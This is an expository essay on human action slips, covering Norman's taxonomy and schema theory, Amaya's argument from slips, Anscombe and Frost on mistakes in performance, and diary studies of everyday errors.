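# How Representational Theories of Mind Explain Action Slips

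## What is an action slip, and what is a representational theory of mind?

An action slip is an everyday error in which a person intends to do one thing, is able to do it, and does something else without noticing. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) gives an example from Norman's own commute. Suppose that one day he means to drive from the university to the fish store instead of going home as usual. The two routes are almost the same, except that he has to leave his usual road at one point to reach the store. He drives past that point and arrives home without any fish.

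Most slips are about as minor as this one, but the same kind of error contributes to disasters in aviation, medicine and industry. Slips also interest psychologists and philosophers because the trouble seems to lie somewhere between a person's intention and their movements. The driver, for example, knew where the store was and wanted to go there. Many explanations of slips therefore start from a representational theory of mind, which holds that beliefs and intentions are internal states that carry content and cause behaviour.

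### The marks of a slip

Norman defines a slip as performing an action one did not intend. In *Oops! I Did it Again*, Mylopoulos (2021) objects that this definition is too broad. Someone who plans to take the garbage out after dinner, and then lies on the couch with a book, has acted against an earlier intention, but she may have changed her mind. Whether an action is a slip depends on the person's governing intention, which is the one that starts and sustains what she is doing at the time.

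*The Argument from Slips* (Amaya, 2015) defines slips as actions contrary to a governing intention. The driver is on that road because he intends to buy fish, so he slips when he pulls into his own driveway. If he had given up on the fish halfway, driving home would have been the right thing to do.

The person must also be able to do what she intends. The driver knows the way to the store, and nothing blocks the road. The slip is also inadvertent. Until he notices it, the drive feels to him like any other, and a passenger who had not heard about the fish would see nothing odd in it. Finally, a slip has what Amaya calls a "quick and easy cure". Once the driver notices the mismatch, he can turn the car round without having to practise or fight an urge.

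Researchers disagree about whether omissions count as slips. Mylopoulos describes a pedestrian who waits at a red light, gets lost in thought and fails to see it turn green. Mylopoulos does not count this as a slip, because the pedestrian fails to carry out her intention at all rather than carrying it out wrongly. Norman uses the term more broadly and includes cases such as forgetting to mail a letter. The fish-store case is a slip on both views, because the driver leaves out a turn and, while acting on the intention to get to the store, keeps driving along a route that does not lead there.

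Three police cases in *Out of Habit* (Amaya 2020) help to separate slips from similar errors. In Chicago in April 2009, an officer tased someone because he wrongly judged that the person was attacking him. This is a planning mistake, because the officer did what he intended to do but acted on a false belief. In Honolulu in September 2010, an officer lost his temper and tased a suspect for 30 seconds, although the rule limited bursts to five seconds. That looks like weakness of will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes as acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement. It fits only if the officer judged, while he held the trigger, that he ought to let go.

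Amaya's example of a slip is a police shooting in Oakland on 1 January 2009. Johannes Mehserle, an officer on a station platform, warned Oscar Grant that he would tase him, then drew his handgun and shot him dead. Mehserle carried the gun on his right side and the taser on his left. The prosecution argued that he meant to shoot. The defence argued that he had trained for a long time with the gun but only a few hours with the taser, which had left him with a routine of drawing from the right. The court found him guilty of manslaughter. Amaya treats the shooting as a slip based on the court record, but he allows that Mehserle's state of mind may have been different. He also insists that calling something a slip does not excuse it.

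Errors caused by lack of skill also differ from slips. Mylopoulos gives the example of a novice gymnast who tries her first cartwheel, stops short and ends up in a handstand. She carried out her intention wrongly, but she did not yet know how to carry it out correctly. Expert golfers who suffer from "the yips", a wrist spasm during an easy putt, have the skill but no easy cure. According to one influential theory, the spasm comes from paying too much attention to the details of a normally automatic stroke, whereas people slip when they pay too little attention.

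Noticing a tic, such as those of people with Tourette's syndrome, does not make it go away. And some failures are accidents rather than errors by the agent. The psychologist James Reason, whom the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, imagines a pedestrian who has done nothing wrong but fails to cross the street because falling space debris strikes him down.

### Beliefs and intentions as representations

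An observer cannot pick out a slip by looking at the movements alone. Baars, in *When the Same Action Is Not the Same Act*, makes the point with the Reverend William Spooner, who supposedly told a student that he had "tasted two worms" when he meant "wasted two terms". Imagine that Spooner then repeats the phrase on purpose, in the same tone and at the same speed. The two utterances sound alike, but only the first fails to carry out his intention, and only the first is likely to surprise him. (Norman mentions evidence that Spooner planned many of his famous reversals, in which case those were not slips.)

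So anyone who calls a behaviour a slip has to say what the person intended, which raises the question of what it is to have an intention. The representational theory of mind, whose best-known modern defender was the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is one answer. On this view, the driver's intention is a real state inside him, roughly as an address is a real entry in a notebook.

The state has content, meaning that it is about something. The driver's intention is about going to the fish store, and it is satisfied only if he goes there. His belief is about certain roads, and it is true only if they run as he thinks. A state can keep its content even when the world doesn't match it, just as a map can show a bridge that no longer stands.

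The state is also stored, so the driver may form his intention at lunchtime and still have it when he starts the car, and he keeps his knowledge of the roads for years without thinking about it. Mylopoulos extends this to bodily skill. On the account she adopts, long-term memory holds schemas, which are units of know-how for familiar actions. A schema for reaching and grasping might specify that the arm extends and moves towards the object, and that the hand opens and then closes to fit it. The schema doesn't specify how far to reach or how hard to grip, and the agent's perception of the object supplies those values each time.

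Lastly, the state has a causal role. It produces behaviour in a way that depends on its content. The dependence on content matters because an intention can cause behaviour in the wrong way. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber forms the intention to let his falling partner go, and forming it makes him so nervous that his grip loosens. The intention caused the partner's fall by making the climber nervous, but he did not let go in order to carry it out.

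In a slip, by contrast, the person's intention still influences the action. Mylopoulos argues that someone who pours orange juice on her cereal does so because she intended to pour something into the bowl; had she intended to eat a spoonful of cereal, she would have done something else. Amaya finds the same pattern in the Oakland case. Mehserle moved back from Grant, which makes sense with a taser because tasers work badly at very close range, and he pulled the trigger once, although police train to fire a handgun two or three times in succession. On this reading, his intention to use the taser shaped much of what he did, even though he was holding the wrong weapon.

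If beliefs are stored states, a person can have a belief without using it. The driver still knows where the fish store is when he passes the turn, and he could have given a passenger directions if asked at that moment. Amaya makes this point about a person who has just moved house and drives by habit to her old address: if someone had asked her on the way how to get home, she would probably have described a different route from the one she was taking.

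His explanation is that people can store far more information than they can bring to mind at once. When they are tired, hurried, or busy with something else, they act on the part that is active, and habits fill in the rest. On this account, a stored belief is a state that remains in memory and could guide action. An active belief is one that the processes controlling action are using now.

This distinction lets us describe the driver's slip without saying that he had forgotten where the store was or briefly believed it was at his house. Either description would turn the slip into a planning mistake, and neither fits how quickly he recognises what he has done. Amaya similarly thinks it gratuitous to suppose that Mehserle acted on a belief that he was holding the taser. However, the distinction does not by itself show that beliefs are stored items. Dispositionalists, who hold that believing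 something means being disposed to act, think and feel in characteristic ways, would describe the same driver differently.

### Reasons and mechanisms

We can explain what the driver did in two ways. One is to give his reasons. He took the main road because he wanted fish and believed the store was in that direction. This kind of explanation shows how the action made sense from the agent's point of view, and it works well for most of the drive.

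This kind of explanation fails for the missed turn, because nothing the driver wanted or believed was a reason to go straight on. Amaya imagines asking the person who has moved house why she is taking the freeway south when her new home is in the north, and expects that she would have no answer.

The other way is to give a mechanistic explanation, which identifies the parts of a system, describes what each part does, and shows how their organisation produces the behaviour. In a toilet cistern, for example, rising water lifts a float, the float moves an arm, and the arm closes a valve. This arrangement explains, without appealing to reasons, why the tank always fills to the same level and why it overflows when the float sticks.

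Psychologists who study slips want something similar for human action. The parts they propose include stored intentions, schemas and processes of attention. The activities include activating a schema, triggering a movement and checking a result. The organisation is what acts on what, and in which order. Norman classified slips by where in such a sequence something goes wrong. A good account should explain the successful drive to the fish store as well as the failed one, since both involve the same parts.

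The line between reasons and mechanisms is less clear than this suggests. In *Out of Habit*, Amaya argues that acting out of habit can be a way of acting for a reason, provided that the person acquired the habit because it served intentions like the present one. The driver has a good reason to have a habit of driving home along that road, but the habit is a bad one to follow when he wants fish. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why the driver followed the habit on this occasion when he also knew the way to the store. Explaining that requires looking at how habits and stored knowledge compete for control.

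One of Norman's own slips shows how the two kinds of explanation can apply to a single error. While leading a conference discussion of papers on the representation of knowledge, he said that one talk told the audience nothing of the "reputation" of the information, then paused and corrected himself to "representation". He had doubts about the speaker's reputation, which suggests a motive. But a motive alone does not explain why the doubt came out in a sentence where the intended word was the same part of speech as "reputation" and began and ended in the same way. Norman concludes that most slips have several causes acting together.

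### How slips became evidence

The American psychologist William James described an action slip in 1890. He wrote that very absent-minded people have gone to their bedroom to dress for dinner, taken off one garment after another and got into bed. But the first large collections of slips were of speech errors. The Austrian linguist Rudolf Meringer and his colleague Carl Mayer published theirs in 1895, and Sigmund Freud drew on Meringer's material for *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* in 1901.

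According to *Agency and Mistakes* (Amaya, 2022), Freud thought slips resulted from motives that people found emotionally threatening and kept hidden in their minds, not from mere glitches in the brain. On this view, the driver who comes home without fish perhaps did not want fish, or did not want to please whoever had asked for it. But an interpreter can nearly always find such a wish afterwards, and the slip itself provides little evidence of whether the person had it.

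Norman nonetheless thought Freud was right that several mechanisms work in parallel, mostly outside consciousness, and that a slip results when they compete. He considered this part of the theory important and kept it. The other part concerned the particular memories and beliefs of Freud's patients, and Norman argued that a theory of how slips come about does not need it. Freud's approach has since lost much of its influence, although some philosophers still take a similar one.

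From the 1970s, Reason and others collected slips of action more systematically by asking ordinary people to keep diaries of them. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 from his own collection and the rest from Reason and other sources. Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, used diary records of nearly 600 slips and mistakes to study how people notice their own errors.

In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, Jónsdóttir, Adólfsdóttir, Cortez and colleagues (2007) studied how often healthy people make slips. Patients often complain of absent-mindedness after a minor head injury or whiplash, and it is hard to judge such complaints without knowing how absent-minded healthy people are. The researchers therefore repeated Reason's study with 189 healthy volunteers, who wrote down their action slips for a week. The volunteers recorded an average of 6.4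 slips each, a little under one a day, though the number varied widely between people (standard deviation 4.9). The number of slips was not higher in people who felt more stressed, but it had a weak positive correlation with memory failures reported on a questionnaire.

Other diary studies have looked at which slips people make. Mylopoulos reports estimates that up to 40% of slips are habit intrusions, in which a familiar routine takes over from the intended one, as it does on the way to the fish store. Reason also observed that the wrong action nearly always comes from the person's own repertoire and tends to be something they have often done before. This is some evidence that slips are not random noise in the muscles.

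The numbers should be treated with more caution than the examples, because a diary contains only the slips that its owner noticed, remembered and thought worth writing down. Norman points out that some slips never come to light, and that omissions are especially easy to miss, since a person who forgets both the action and the intention to do it has little to alert her or anyone else. The average of 6.4 therefore covers only recorded slips, and the true figure may well be higher. Diaries could also easily overstate the share of habit intrusions, which they put at 40%, because a driver who arrives at the wrong place will find out, while someone who skips a vitamin pill may not.

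Norman gave no percentages for his own collection because he thought they would mislead. The psychologist Donald MacKay was more hopeful, and argued that natural collections can support reasonable estimates if the missing cases are random with respect to the question being studied. That condition looks hard to meet for omissions. Norman suggested that accurate counts would probably require researchers to search video recordings of long stretches of behaviour for errors. They would still have to ask a man who drove home whether he had meant to go there, because the recording would look much the same either way.

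## What makes a slip an error rather than just another piece of behaviour?

Suppose that the day after he came home without fish, the driver makes exactly the same drive from the university to his driveway, but this time he means to go home. Nothing has gone wrong. Amaya makes the same point about the person who has moved house. If she had decided to go back to her old address to fetch something, the same drive would have been a success.

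The driver moves in the same way on both days, so the first drive is an error only in relation to what he intended.

The standard might instead come from outside the driver. In *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, Felix (2015) proposes explaining actions by the norms of the situation rather than by the agent's intentions. People mostly do what others would expect of them in a given place, and even their slips tend to come close to it. This helps explain why a slip takes the form it does, but it is less helpful in explaining why the slip is an error. No norm requires the driver to buy fish, and if there is a norm of going home after work, he complied with it. Felix still includes the governing intention in her definition of a slip.

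### Mistakes in performance

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this kind of error in *Intention* (1957), in a passage that Frost (2012) quotes in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose both lists say butter, but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list, but the shopper can't, because in his case "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance".

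Anscombe adds that the mismatch alone must constitute the mistake. A man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it, will come home without any, but she would not say that he had made a mistake in performance. Similarly, if the fish store had closed down the week before, the driver would have come home without fish but would not have slipped.

Not every mistake in performance is a slip. If the shopper picked up the margarine because he believed it was butter, he made a planning mistake. Anscombe has a cleaner example, in which someone says to herself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone thinks that false beliefs explain all mistakes in performance. Frost disagrees and sides with Anscombe, pointing out that a person can know exactly where the button is and still stub her thumb on the side of the machine. No false belief explains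 that mistake either, though it is clumsiness rather than a slip, since slips are usually smooth, practised actions.

Later philosophers turned Anscombe's contrast into a general claim about mental states, which they call direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas the world should come to match an intention. John Searle, who did most to popularise the idea, explains it by how a mismatch would be corrected. If the driver believes that the store is on the left and it is on the right, he can correct the mismatch by changing his belief. But if he intends to go to the store and drives home, he can't correct the mistake by changing his intention, because he will still have missed the turn even if he decides in his driveway that he would rather be at home.

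Philosophers call what an agent has to do to carry out an intention its satisfaction conditions, and the drive home fails them.

A person can fail to carry out an intention without making a slip. The driver, for example, might have dropped the plan to buy fish or met a roadblock. An unsatisfied desire is not enough for a slip either because, as Frost notes, a desire sets no standard for what a person does until they decide to act on it. If the driver was tired and longing for his armchair, driving home gave him something he wanted, but it was still a mistake because he was acting on the intention to buy fish.

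### Two senses of comparison

The claim that we find the error by comparing the driver's intention with what he did has two meanings, depending on the sense of "comparing". Confusing them leads to bad arguments about how the mind works.

In one sense, the comparison is a matter of content. What the driver intended and where he went determine whether the drive satisfies the intention, whether or not anyone checks. The shopper's basket fails to match his list as soon as he puts the margarine in it, even if the list stays in his pocket all afternoon.

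In the other sense, comparing is something that happens at a particular time, as when the shopper takes out the list and checks the basket against it. This takes effort, and he can do it badly. A process of this kind inside an agent is called a comparator, and whether human brains contain comparators for action is a question for experiments.

An unnoticed slip is an error in the first sense, even though no check in the second sense has detected it. If the driver passes the exit at 5:40 and realises at 6:00, he made the mistake twenty minutes before he noticed it. Noticing it can't be what made the drive an error, because there had to be an error for him to notice. A check can also take place without an error, as when a driver worries that he has missed his exit and then sees it ahead.

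Felix quotes a working definition by Baars, on which a slip is an action that people would soon recognise as unintended if they became aware of it. On this definition, an action can be a slip even if nobody ever notices it. Felix adds that people who do notice may stubbornly carry on, or pretend that they meant it all along to avoid looking foolish. The action is still a slip in either case.

So the fact that slips are errors is not evidence that the brain checks actions against intentions. Evidence for such checking has to come from studies of how people catch their slips. A theory without comparators can still treat slips as errors, provided it allows that people have intentions with content.

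### Which intention sets the standard?

The driver is doing several things at once, and more than one of his states could serve as the standard for error. Amaya writes in *Slip-Proof Actions* that many theorists believe a hierarchy of states guides action, with general policies and large-scale intentions at the top and the representations that control the fine details of movement at the bottom. Whether the driver makes an error in the fish-store case depends on which layer we use as the standard.

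Motor commands are at the lowest level. As the driver passes the exit, these might be to hold the wheel steady and keep light pressure on the accelerator. His hands and foot do exactly that, so if motor commands were the standard, there would be no error.

The next layer up is the present step, meaning what the driver needed to do next, given where he was going and what he knew about the roads. He needed to leave the main road, and he failed to. But he followed his usual road well, and if we treat whatever was steering him at that moment as an intention to stay on it, he satisfied that intention. If the most immediate guiding state sets the standard, nearly every slip counts as a success.

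He plainly did not satisfy the intention above the present step, which was to drive to the fish store. Above that intention is the goal of having fish for dinner. If his wife happened to buy some on her way home, that goal would be met, but he would still have slipped. He would also have slipped even if he had a general policy of going home after work and complied with it.

The standard therefore comes from an intermediate level, the governing intention that started this drive and kept it going. This fits Amaya's description of a slip, in which the agent performs or omits a subordinate action inappropriately, given her overarching intention and her beliefs. Going straight on was wrong because, according to the driver's own beliefs about the roads, it would not take him to the store. Passing the exit was a mistake even if he had no separate intention about it.

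Amaya puts the fault in the agent's plan, by which he means the arrangement of steps that guides the agent in carrying out an intention. People improvise much of this arrangement as they go. The plan can contain a wrong step, have the right steps in the wrong order, or lack a step. Such a fault differs from a planning mistake in the sense used so far, because there was nothing wrong with the driver's intention or his beliefs about the roads.

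If a slip always involves a subordinate action, there should be a level below which slips cannot happen, as Amaya concludes. An action is basic for an agent if she doesn't have to do anything else as a means to it, and he proposes that these are exactly the actions she cannot slip in performing. Clenching a fist is a traditional example. Things can still go wrong at this level, as the stubbed thumb shows, but they are not slips in Amaya's sense. Below basic actions, the motor system handles the details for the agent. If a driver's hand overshoots the wheel by a centimetre and corrects itself, it has missed a target, but it would be odd to call that the driver's slip.

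The layers also affect when an error is complete. Frost says that a shopper with margarine in his cart has already made a local mistake, but he can still rescue the whole trip by checking the cart before he pays. The driver's failure to take the exit is also complete once he has passed it, but his trip to the store is not yet a failure. If he notices after a minute and turns round, he will have slipped and still bought fish on the same journey. Frost thinks, however, that the shopper couldn't seriously insist that he hadn't finished yet if he had left the store without butter.

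### The argument from slips

So far, the driver's intention has served only as a standard for judging what he did. Amaya goes further, using slips to argue that every action done for a reason includes an attempt to carry out an intention, and that the agent's reasons do not determine what that attempt will be.

He models the argument on one that David Hume used about perception in 1748. In an illusion, a thing looks different from how it really is, and the person who sees it usually cannot tell that anything is wrong. Defenders of the argument infer that illusions and accurate perceptions have an experience in common. An accurate perception is then that experience plus the right connection to an object. This counts against naïve realism, the view that the things we perceive are themselves part of the perceptual state. Amaya's version for action runs roughly as follows:

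1. In a slip, a person acts on an intention but does not act as she intended.
2. To the person herself, the slip normally feels like a successful action. To an observer who doesn't know what she intended, it normally looks like one.
3. We can explain this likeness if both contain a competent attempt to execute an intention.
4. In a successful action, the agent's reasons shape the attempt correctly. In a slip they don't.
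5. So an attempt of this kind can occur without reasons that properly line up with it.
6. So the agent's reasons do not constitute what she does, even when she succeeds.

Amaya argues against a view he calls naïve rationalism, which he finds in philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein, especially followers of Anscombe. On this view, an agent's reasons are part of what makes her action the action it is, roughly as a statue's shape is part of what makes it that statue. The reasons do not cause the action from outside. Anscombe's example is a man who pumps water into a house to poison the people inside. Followers of Anscombe think that, apart from his bodily movements and their effects, what he is doing cannot be described without mentioning his reasons. If they are right, it should be possible to identify an agent's reasons from the structure of what she does.

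It is difficult to read a person's reasons off the structure of her action when she slips. The person who has moved house walks to her car, leaves the parking lot, turns left and takes the freeway. She does some of these things as means to others, and all of them in order to get home. Read this way, her action implies that she had some reason for going to the old address. But she wasn't reasoning much at all, and Amaya thinks this reading distorts the case. It either makes her look irrational, by giving her reasons that conflict with what she knew, or makes the mistake look more sensible than it was, by giving her a decent reason for going there.

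Some philosophers have used similar arguments to claim that every action contains or follows an inner act of trying. Amaya says that this conclusion would need further argument. He claims only that the agent makes the attempt for reasons, and that these reasons do not settle whether it will be the right attempt. So the driver's attempt to reach the fish store can be the drive itself, and we don't have to imagine a private act of trying behind it.

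The weak point of the argument is the third step. Two things can look the same without having the same parts. Some philosophers of perception, the disjunctivists, reject Hume's argument on these grounds, because they think a perception and an illusion are different kinds of mental state, however alike they seem. A critic could say the same about slips. Perhaps the driver only appears to be executing his intention, and what he does is too insensitive to his reasons to count as executing it. His case might be more like that of Davidson's climber, whose intention makes him so nervous that his grip loosens.

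Amaya replies that slips are much closer to the right response than that. The person who has moved house drives to her old home rather than to her uncle's. Someone who gets a partner's name wrong says their child's name, not the president's. In collections of slips, too, old habits replace new routines, and words replace others of the same grammatical category and often of related meaning. In Amaya's view, the intention still guides what the person does, so they execute it incorrectly but come reasonably close to executing it correctly.

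I think that would be persuasive against the comparison with the climber, whose nervousness is unrelated to what he intends.

It is less decisive against a follower of Anscombe, who can agree that the intention shapes the slip and still deny that slips and successes have a common ingredient. She could say instead that a person exercises the same capacity in both cases, but exercises it badly when she slips.

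### Two ways of explaining slips away

The argument assumes that a person who slips is acting on an intention and has no false belief that would explain the error. Amaya defends both assumptions in *Out of Habit*. His opponents hold that whenever someone acts with an intention, her beliefs about how to achieve it guide what she does. Slips look like counterexamples, so a defender of this principle has to show either that the person who slips is not acting on an intention or that a belief does guide the slip.

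One argument that no intention is at work starts from Davidson's view that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. A naval officer who sinks the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, intentionally sinks the ship in front of him but does not intentionally sink the *Bismarck*. Some philosophers argue that slips have no description under which they are intentional. On Amaya's reading, Mehserle did not shoot Grant intentionally, and "subduing a suspect" is too general to pick out the mistake. Amaya answers by describing the mistake piece by piece. Mehserle drew the weapon from his right holster, held it in both hands and pulled the trigger, all intentionally. Likewise, the driver intentionally kept to the main road, although he did not intentionally drive home.

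Another answer is that the habit interfered with the agent's intention. The Stroop task is a clear case of interference. People have to name the colour of a printed word that names a different colour, and reading is so automatic that they often start to say the word. Norman and others have likened slips to this, but Amaya sees important differences. In the Stroop task, the word interferes while people are trying to name the colour, and knowing about the problem does not remove it. In a slip, there is usually no sign of a second, competing attempt, and noticing the error is normally enough to stop it. The habit also runs because of the intention, as when Mehserle reached for his right side because he had decided to draw a weapon.

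Amaya cites Mehserle's deft movements as evidence that there was no competing attempt. This evidence is rather indirect, because two processes could compete in the brain without making the hand hesitate. But the point about why the habit ran does not depend on this evidence.

The other strategy is to say that the agent briefly had a false belief. Some errors do involve one. Felix describes a professor who knocked on his own office door and then said he had thought it was his neighbour's. She contrasts him with another professor, late for lunch, who hurried past the door of the restaurant he meant to enter, though he had no false belief about which door it was. Could we still say that the driver believed, for a minute or two, that the way to the fish store was straight on?

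Amaya objects that beliefs combine with a person's other beliefs and goals, so a false belief should show up in more than one kind of behaviour. If Mehserle had believed that his taser was on his right, and remembered that he carried the two weapons on opposite sides, he would have reached to his left if he had wanted his gun. If he also remembered that the taser was set up for a cross-draw, he might have reached for it with his left hand. Slips, which Amaya calls "island mistakes", don't usually spread in this way. The action that intrudes is also nearly always a well-rehearsed one, whereas a new belief could easily lead to something the person had never done before.

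A defender of the belief account could reply that minds are fragmented, and that some beliefs operate only in narrow circumstances. Amaya accepts this, but he thinks that even an isolated belief tends to give way when the person gets conflicting information, whereas a habit depends on past practice and can survive any amount of information. The police training in Oakland illustrates the difference, because it gave officers the right information but little chance to build a new routine. Instructors warned them about confusing the two weapons. However, the officers did their ten hours of taser training without their guns, and at the start of each shift they received one of two belts at random, one with the weapons on opposite sides and the other with both on the same side.

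When someone points out the error, people who slip also tend to see at once that they knew better, whereas those who cling to a false belief often reinterpret the evidence to protect it.

This is a good argument against attributing an ordinary belief to the driver. It is weaker when applied to Mehserle, because nobody tested what he would have done if he had wanted his gun, and Amaya presents these scenarios only as unlikely. The argument also doesn't rule out a belief that lasted two seconds and affected only the draw, though it is hard to see what such a belief would explain that the habit doesn't already.

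If Amaya is right, something other than belief connects the intention to the action. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder object that habits have no content, so they cannot make an action reasonable the way beliefs can. Amaya replies that a habit can work like a default rule, where someone with a familiar kind of intention does the usual thing unless a reason against it comes to mind. The habit takes her from the intention to the action without being a further premise in her reasoning. On this account, a representational theory needs the intention to explain why the drive was an error, but may not need a representation at every step to explain the route.

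### Frost's case against direction of fit

Frost argues that philosophers should give up the idea of direction of fit, although he keeps Anscombe's distinction between the two kinds of mistake. Direction of fit assumes that belief and intention stand in the same relation to the world with only the order reversed, so that beliefs ought to fit the world and the world ought to fit intentions. Frost does not think any single relation can play both roles.

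Some philosophers have tried to define the relation without using "ought". Michael Smith suggested that a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, while an unsatisfied desire tends to persist and disposes her to change things. Frost gives counterexamples to both claims. Someone who wants a car to be red now may drop the desire on seeing that it isn't, and someone who trusts a friend may go on believing the friend is innocent despite appearances to the contrary.

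If we keep the "ought", we have to find a kind of norm that applies equally to beliefs and to desires and intentions. Moral norms won't do, because some desires are wicked and the world ought not to match them. Frost thinks the only plausible candidate is a bare standard of correctness. But that standard applies to every belief, since every belief is either true or false, and not to every intention. For example, the man looking for shark tackle never buys any, so there is no purchase to assess.

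The last difficulty is that beliefs and intentions have different kinds of content. People can believe almost any proposition, such as that two and two make four, whereas they intend to do things. A theorist can remove this difference by allowing intentions to have any proposition as their content, but then intentions lose their special connection with action, which was the reason for distinguishing them.

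Frost traces these troubles to the thought that the world can be at fault. If someone can no longer get into last year's jeans and complains that they ought to fit her, she is being petulant, because jeans, unlike agents, can't recognise a demand or do anything to meet it. When the driver ends up at home, the fault lies in his driving, not in the roads or in his car being in the wrong place.

Frost proposes comparing beliefs with events instead of with other mental states. A belief is a state to which a standard of truth applies, and a false belief is a mistake by that standard. A performance is an event to which a standard of success applies, where success means doing what one has in mind to do. He calls performances telic events, from the Greek word for an end or goal. The standard of success applies only to actual performances, so the shark-tackle case is no longer a problem.

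This criticism weakens the explanation of slips less than it might seem to. To call the drive an error, we need a performance and an intention that determines what would count as succeeding in it, but the intention doesn't have to be a mirror image of belief. Frost's alternative includes both the performance and the intention, and changes only the order of explanation. Representationalists usually start with an inner state and ask whether the behaviour fits it, while Frost starts with the performance and understands intentions by the standards they set for it. A representationalist could accept this as an account of the error, but she would still have to show that a stored state in the driver sets the standard for the drive, and that the same state helped to produce the movements that took him home.

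## How does a correct intention produce the wrong action?

The driver's intention to buy fish was correct, and he still had it when he passed the exit. To explain how he ended up in his own driveway, a theory has to describe what happens between forming an intention and moving. Norman developed such a theory from his collection of slips, and later computer models build on it.

### From intention to movement

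In Norman's theory, an intention is the highest schema in a hierarchy. He calls it the parent schema because it activates child schemas for the parts of the action. An intention to drive home activates schemas for following the route, keeping up speed, braking and avoiding obstacles. Each of these can have child schemas of its own, down to the movements of the hands and feet. If the action is well practised, the person only has to specify the top level. The rest runs largely by itself and needs attention only at critical points, which is why the driver can talk to a passenger.

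Each schema has trigger conditions, which specify the situation in which it should run. The schema runs when it is active enough and the situation matches these conditions well enough. Both are needed because a schema can be active when it should not run. The braking schema, for example, is active for the whole drive, but the driver should brake only at certain moments.

These two requirements trade off, so the more active a schema is, the rougher the match it can run on. Norman did not require an exact match, because that would have made many of the slips he observed impossible. One person stopped the car and, meaning to unbuckle the seatbelt, unbuckled a watchband instead. A watchband is a poor match for a seatbelt, but both are straps with buckles, and the unbuckling schema was presumably very active.

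Norman supposes that the driver plans the route to the fish store as a deviation from the route home, driving as usual but leaving the road at the exit for the store. The deviation requires a new schema, which must be active enough when the exit comes into view. If it isn't, the driver follows the usual route.

Norman classified slips by where the fault occurs in this process. These are his main categories, each with an example from his article.

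| Where the fault lies | Kind of slip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | Mode error: misreading the situation | Reaching up to take off glasses one is not wearing |
| | Description error: specifying the action too loosely | Throwing a dirty T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket |
| Activating schemas | Capture error: a more practised routine takes over | Counting photocopies "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after playing cards |
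| | Data-driven activation: something in the surroundings activates a schema | Dialling the number on the door in front of one instead of the secretary's phone number |
| | Associative activation: one schema activates a related one | Naming the Lick Observatory while picturing the one at Palomar |
| | Loss of activation: a schema fades too soon | Standing at the refrigerator with no idea why |
| Triggering schemas | Spoonerism: parts change places | Saying "Ruman and Normalhart" |
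| | Blend: two schemas run at once | Saying "clut" when undecided between "close" and "shut" |
| | Acting on a thought | Answering "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" while counting one's steps on a run |
| | Failure to trigger | Driving to work without stopping at the bank |

Slips from loss of activation also include skipping steps, repeating them or doing them in the wrong order. A student at a salad bar, with croutons in one hand and a five-dollar bill in the other, put down the croutons and tasted the bill.

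Mode errors fit awkwardly into this list. The name comes from early text editors, in which the same keys entered text in one mode and gave commands in another. In one editor, typing "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and left no way to undo the damage. According to Norman, someone who makes this error has a sound intention and carries it out properly, but misjudges the situation. If she believed she was in text mode, though, she made a planning mistake rather than an action slip. The person who reached for the missing glasses is a better candidate for a slip, because he would probably have said he wasn't wearing any if asked.

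Many slips also fit more than one category, as Norman admits. Someone who picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" may have misread the situation, or a habit of answering knocks at the door may have taken over. The driver's slip can be described as a failure of activation, because his schema for the exit was not active enough, or as a capture error, because the practised route home took over. These descriptions are compatible, since the practised route could take over only because the exit schema was weak.

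### What the incidents support

Norman's roughly 1,000 incidents are good evidence that these errors occur. From his own collection, he analysed only slips that the person who made them or an observer had written down immediately, and he tried to record what the person had been thinking and how the slip was discovered. Some of his other sources, such as a study of pilots' errors, did not follow this procedure.

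The incidents are much weaker evidence for the theory. Norman developed the categories from these incidents, so it is unsurprising that they fit, and he says that any way of categorising slips depends on a theory. Like the diaries, the incidents are also a poor guide to how common each kind of slip is.

The theory also doesn't explain some details of individual slips. One person said "You need a pencil to turn that slot" but meant a coin. Norman can explain how a wrong word gets into a sentence, but not why the word was "pencil". He thought that explaining this would require knowing more about the speaker's thoughts and surroundings at the time, and his records rarely included enough of that information.

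He hoped that laboratory experiments would do better and suggested starting with the trade-off between activation and match. If he is right about this trade-off, making a schema more active should lead people to use it in situations that suit it less well.

### Two levels of control

Many schemas are active at once, and some call for incompatible movements. *Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) proposes that people deal with these conflicts at two levels.

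The lower level is called contention scheduling. Schemas that need the same hand, or the same part of memory, inhibit one another, while schemas that can run together may excite one another. For example, when a skilled typist types the word "very", her left middle finger can already move towards the E and her right index finger towards the Y as her left index finger reaches for the V. The R has to wait because it needs the same finger as the V.

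Inhibition enlarges small differences in activation between competing schemas. The more active schema inhibits the other, which then inhibits it less, and the difference grows until one schema passes a threshold and gains control. That schema runs until it reaches its goal, something actively stops it, or a more active schema takes over something it needs. The threshold can differ between schemas and may fall as a schema gets more use.

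The upper level is the supervisory system. People need it when they plan, when something has gone wrong, when a task is new or dangerous, and when they have to overcome a strong habit or a temptation. It influences actions only by raising or lowering the activation of schemas that compete at the lower level, and when it stops, their activation returns to normal. So when the driver decides to go to the fish store, he has to keep the exit schema's activation raised until he reaches the exit.

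If this bias is too weak, the schema that best fits the surroundings and the person's past practice is likely to win. One person in Reason's collection of slips was going through the back porch to get the car out and stopped to put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket. Norman and Shallice count this as a capture error. They explain data-driven errors the same way, except that something the person has just seen or heard activates the winning schema.

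The bias can also lapse. One of the two authors had decided not to take another bite of a rich cake, but ate it after a moment's inattention. The supervisory system had to suppress a habit for as long as the cake was in front of him.

Timing also matters, because a schema that has gained control keeps running until something stops it. Thinking of the fish just before the exit may be enough to make the driver turn, but if he thinks of it just afterwards, he has to turn round.

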